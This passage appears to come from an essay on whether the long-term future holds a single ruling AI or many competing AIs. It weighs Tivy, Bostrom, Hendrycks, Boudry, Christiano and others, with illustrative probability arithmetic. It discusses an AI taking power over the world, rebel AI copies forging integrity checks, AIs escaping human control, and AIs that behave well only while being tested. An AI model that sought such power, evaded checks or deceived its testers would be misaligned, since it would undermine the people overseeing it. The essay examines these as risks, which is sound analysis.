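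The writer Wolf Tivy goes much further in Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), arguing that a lasting singleton is impossible. His main reason is internal conflict. Any large system needs specialised parts, such as armies, intelligence agencies and industries, and each has its own practical interests. A foreign threat gives these parts a reason to cooperate. Once the system rules the world, that threat is gone and the parts compete for power, sometimes by war.

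This describes the failure of many empires well, but it applies less clearly to an AI. A general has a career, a family and a fear of dismissal, whereas a copy of an AI might have no interests apart from the common goal. The ruler could also restart the copy regularly to limit drift. Tivy is probably right that specialisation creates a risk of division, but he does not show that the risk is too large for such a ruler to manage.

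Copying errors are a much smaller problem. A computer can calculate a short number, called a checksum, from a model's weights and compare it with the original's. With a 256-bit checksum, the chance that a random error would go unnoticed is about one in 10⁷⁷. A rebel copy might forge the result, so the ruler would need to run the check on computers that the rebel could not reach.

Tivy's second reason is that values stop making sense as the world changes. He says that Americans had a clear idea of liberty in the eighteenth century, but that it has become ambiguous, partly because of its own success. Fast technological progress would do the same to an AI's values. An AI ruler that refused to update its values might govern a world it no longer understood, but updating them might lead it to want something else. Checking copies for errors wouldn't solve this problem, because it would preserve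 the words of a goal without settling what they should mean in a new situation.

Tivy neglects the possibility that a ruler with no rivals could slow or stop technological progress. States adopt disruptive technology partly because their rivals will adopt it if they don't. Without that pressure, the ruler could keep the world close to the one its values were made for, and so might rule a stagnant world for a very long time.

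Tivy also argues from mathematical logic. Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that a consistent formal system able to do basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Related results make it hard for an AI to prove that a successor using the same rules of reasoning will be trustworthy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years looking for designs with provably stable values, and Tivy treats its failure to find any as a sign that none exist. But a system can be reliable even if nobody can prove it, as with software that banks have run for decades without such a proof. The lack of a proof gives more reason to doubt that an AI's values would stay stable for a billion years than for a century.

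Tivy mentions an AI whose eastern and western data centres end up in an armed dispute. A signal can reach anywhere on Earth in a fraction of a second, so distance would not be the main cause of such a dispute. Distance would matter more beyond Earth, because a message takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars and more than four years to reach the nearest star. A copy of the AI near that star would have to govern by itself, and the ruler would learn of a rebellion there only years later. Bostrom's definition allows for several singletons in the universe if they are too far apart to affect each other.

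How long each arrangement lasts determines which is more common in the long run. Suppose a divided world has a 10% chance of uniting in any century, while a united one has a 1% chance of breaking up. The world would then be united about 91% of the time (10 ÷ 11). If the chances were swapped, it would be united only about 9% of the time. Bostrom's argument about a second transition is therefore much stronger if he is also right that a singleton could be permanent.

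### Natural selection among AIs

A world that stayed divided might still change into something nobody wanted. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines digital minds that can copy themselves quickly. Minds that spend time on art, friendship or play have fewer resources left for making copies, so minds that only work come to outnumber them. In a more extreme version, competition eliminates consciousness because being conscious gives no competitive advantage. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be needed to stop this.

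If competition lasts, a small difference in growth rate is enough for one kind of mind to far outnumber another. If two kinds start out equally common, and one grows by 10% a year and the other by 9%, the first will outnumber the second by 100 to 1 after about 500 years.

Assadi calls such a result an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming may be an early case, since no one decided that nearly everyone should become a farmer. The first farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory.

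Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, very strong cooperation among many powers, or a lasting advantage for defence, which would let a group ignore its competitors. If prevention requires at least one of these, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three fail. Someone who gave the first a 50% chance of failing, the second 60% if the first failed, and the third 70% if both had failed would put the chance of an evolutionary future at 21% or more. Assadi wants only to show that dismissing the danger takes a lot of confidence, and does not defend any particular figure.

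Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks natural selection among AIs has already begun. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AIs meet the usual conditions for selection because they vary, new models inherit traits from old ones, and the more successful models have more successors. He expects companies and governments to adopt whichever AIs help them beat their rivals, and he expects these AIs to be "deceptive" and "power-seeking" and to "follow weak moral constraints".

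The philosopher Maarten Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, describes a reply he wrote with Simon Friederich. They accept that AIs meet the conditions but point out that dogs do too, and people have bred most dogs to be friendly. Blind selection tends to produce selfishness, but breeders who control reproduction can choose the traits they want, and Boudry thinks AI developers are in this position. Customers want safe products, and even a government that wants killer robots does not want ones that turn on their makers. He points out that flying became much safer even though airlines compete fiercely.

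Airline passengers care strongly about safety because they are on the plane, but an AI that helped its owner by harming other people might still sell well. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark about breeding that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". This is a problem for his argument because developers who reward friendly behaviour may get friendly AIs, or they may get AIs that behave well whenever someone is testing them.

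Boudry agrees with Hendrycks that letting superintelligent AIs compete in a truly Darwinian environment could be very dangerous. They disagree mainly about whether people will allow this to happen. Boudry's reply is strongest while people decide which AIs to build and run. If many AIs had escaped human control, people would no longer be selecting them the way breeders select animals, and Hendrycks's argument would be much stronger.

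*Why might the future be good?* (Christiano, 2013) questions whether even blind selection would favour selfishness among agents that plan well. Suppose one AI wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. Both need resources, so the first has as much reason as the second to gather them and defend itself. Christiano concludes that selection favours patience. If two investors start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year, and one spends four fifths of the income while the other spends one fifth, the one who spends less will be about 19 times as rich after a century, whatever either wants the money for.

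He thinks this has rarely happened because animals don't plan far ahead and parents can't reliably pass on their values. Charities have a similar problem, since each new employee brings values from outside. An AI that could choose its successors' values would not have this problem.

Tomasik finds it plausible that some altruism would survive, but he doubts that altruists would win. Companies and armies also plan strategically, and an egoist who expects to live for billions of years has good reason to be patient. He guesses that the future balance between egoists and altruists may resemble the one among powerful people today, with altruists in the minority.

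While the competition lasts, a patient altruist has to behave much like a patient egoist, saving resources and arming itself instead of helping anyone. It can safely start helping others only after a truce, or once defence has become so easy that its rivals no longer threaten it. If neither happens, its good values will make little difference to anyone.

### Which outcome is safer

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer if many AIs shared power than if one ruled alone. Their example assumes that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning its values are compatible with humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If many AIs share power, about 10% of them will be friendly, so people will almost certainly have some allies.

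Having 10% of rival AIs as allies may be worth much more to people than a 10% chance that a single ruling AI is friendly. People would need only a small part of the world's resources to live well, so a certain 10% share could be enough for everyone, while depending on a single ruler would mean a 90% chance of getting nothing.

The example depends on the number of AIs and on whether their chances are independent.

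| Number of AIs | Chance of at least one ally if independent | Chance if all share the same flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 100 | More than 99.9% | 10% |

The last column is an extreme case, but developers use similar methods and data and copy one another, so the real figures are probably between the two columns. With only three AIs, people would have no ally most of the time even if the chances were independent.

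The AIs would also have to avoid destructive wars. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people could die as bystanders in a long conflict between AIs. If the chance of a war that killed everyone were 1% a year, humanity's chance of survival would fall below 10% after about 230 years, and having many AIs would by then have been no safer than taking a one-time risk on a single ruler.

Finally, the allies would have to be strong enough to affect the outcome. Ten friendly AIs would lose a war against 90 others of equal strength if those 90 united against them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that people could gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. This is plausible if the other 90 have different goals and need partners. But friendly AIs would be at a disadvantage because they would have to protect people, who need air, food and land. Their enemies could threaten those people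 or devote no resources to them. People could also lose influence gradually, without a war.

The comparison changes if alignment usually succeeds. Suppose each AI has a 95% chance of being friendly. A single ruler would then probably be friendly, but 100 independent AIs would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one that was not. The single ruler would be far safer if one hostile AI could kill everyone, perhaps with an engineered disease, but people would still be better off with many AIs if the friendly ones could contain the hostile ones. The choice therefore depends on whether a few AIs could more easily protect people or destroy them.

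Naam argues more broadly for what he calls a plural world, in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. He says plural societies have been more resilient and have done more for people's freedom and well-being, while concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He expects accidents and misuse in a plural world but thinks people can cope with them, as they have with those from earlier technologies. In his view, anyone who wants a single ruling AI needs extremely strong evidence, not just hypothetical dangers.

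History gives good reason to fear concentrated power, but it supports plurality less than Naam suggests. Rival states fought both world wars, in a world that no one ruled. People held the power in all the societies he has in mind, so his argument better supports a world where billions of people control their own AIs than one where the AIs are independent. Rod Deyo, one of his readers, replies that diversity isn't automatically good and asks him to imagine a world with a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

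Bostrom's case for a singleton is that it could solve coordination problems. A good singleton could end arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war, and stop rival colonists from wasting the resources of space in a race to claim them. It could also keep evolution from taking a terrible direction by changing the conditions of competition.

Bostrom also warns that a bad singleton would be hard to correct. When a state is badly governed, people can leave, neighbours can invade, and better-run countries can overtake it or serve as a model for reform. None of this would help under a bad singleton. A good singleton might reduce the risk by deliberately keeping a variety of societies inside it. Bostrom and Naam therefore fear much the same thing, but Bostrom thinks the benefits of a good singleton may sometimes justify the risk.

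A divided world could still unite later, when people know more about how to build a trustworthy ruler, but the choice of a permanent ruler could not be reversed. This is a strong reason to put off a single ruler for as long as the divided world is reasonably safe. But waiting is risky if Bostrom and Hendrycks are right about selection, because competition might change the AIs, and perhaps people too, so much that whoever finally made the choice would no longer want what people want now.
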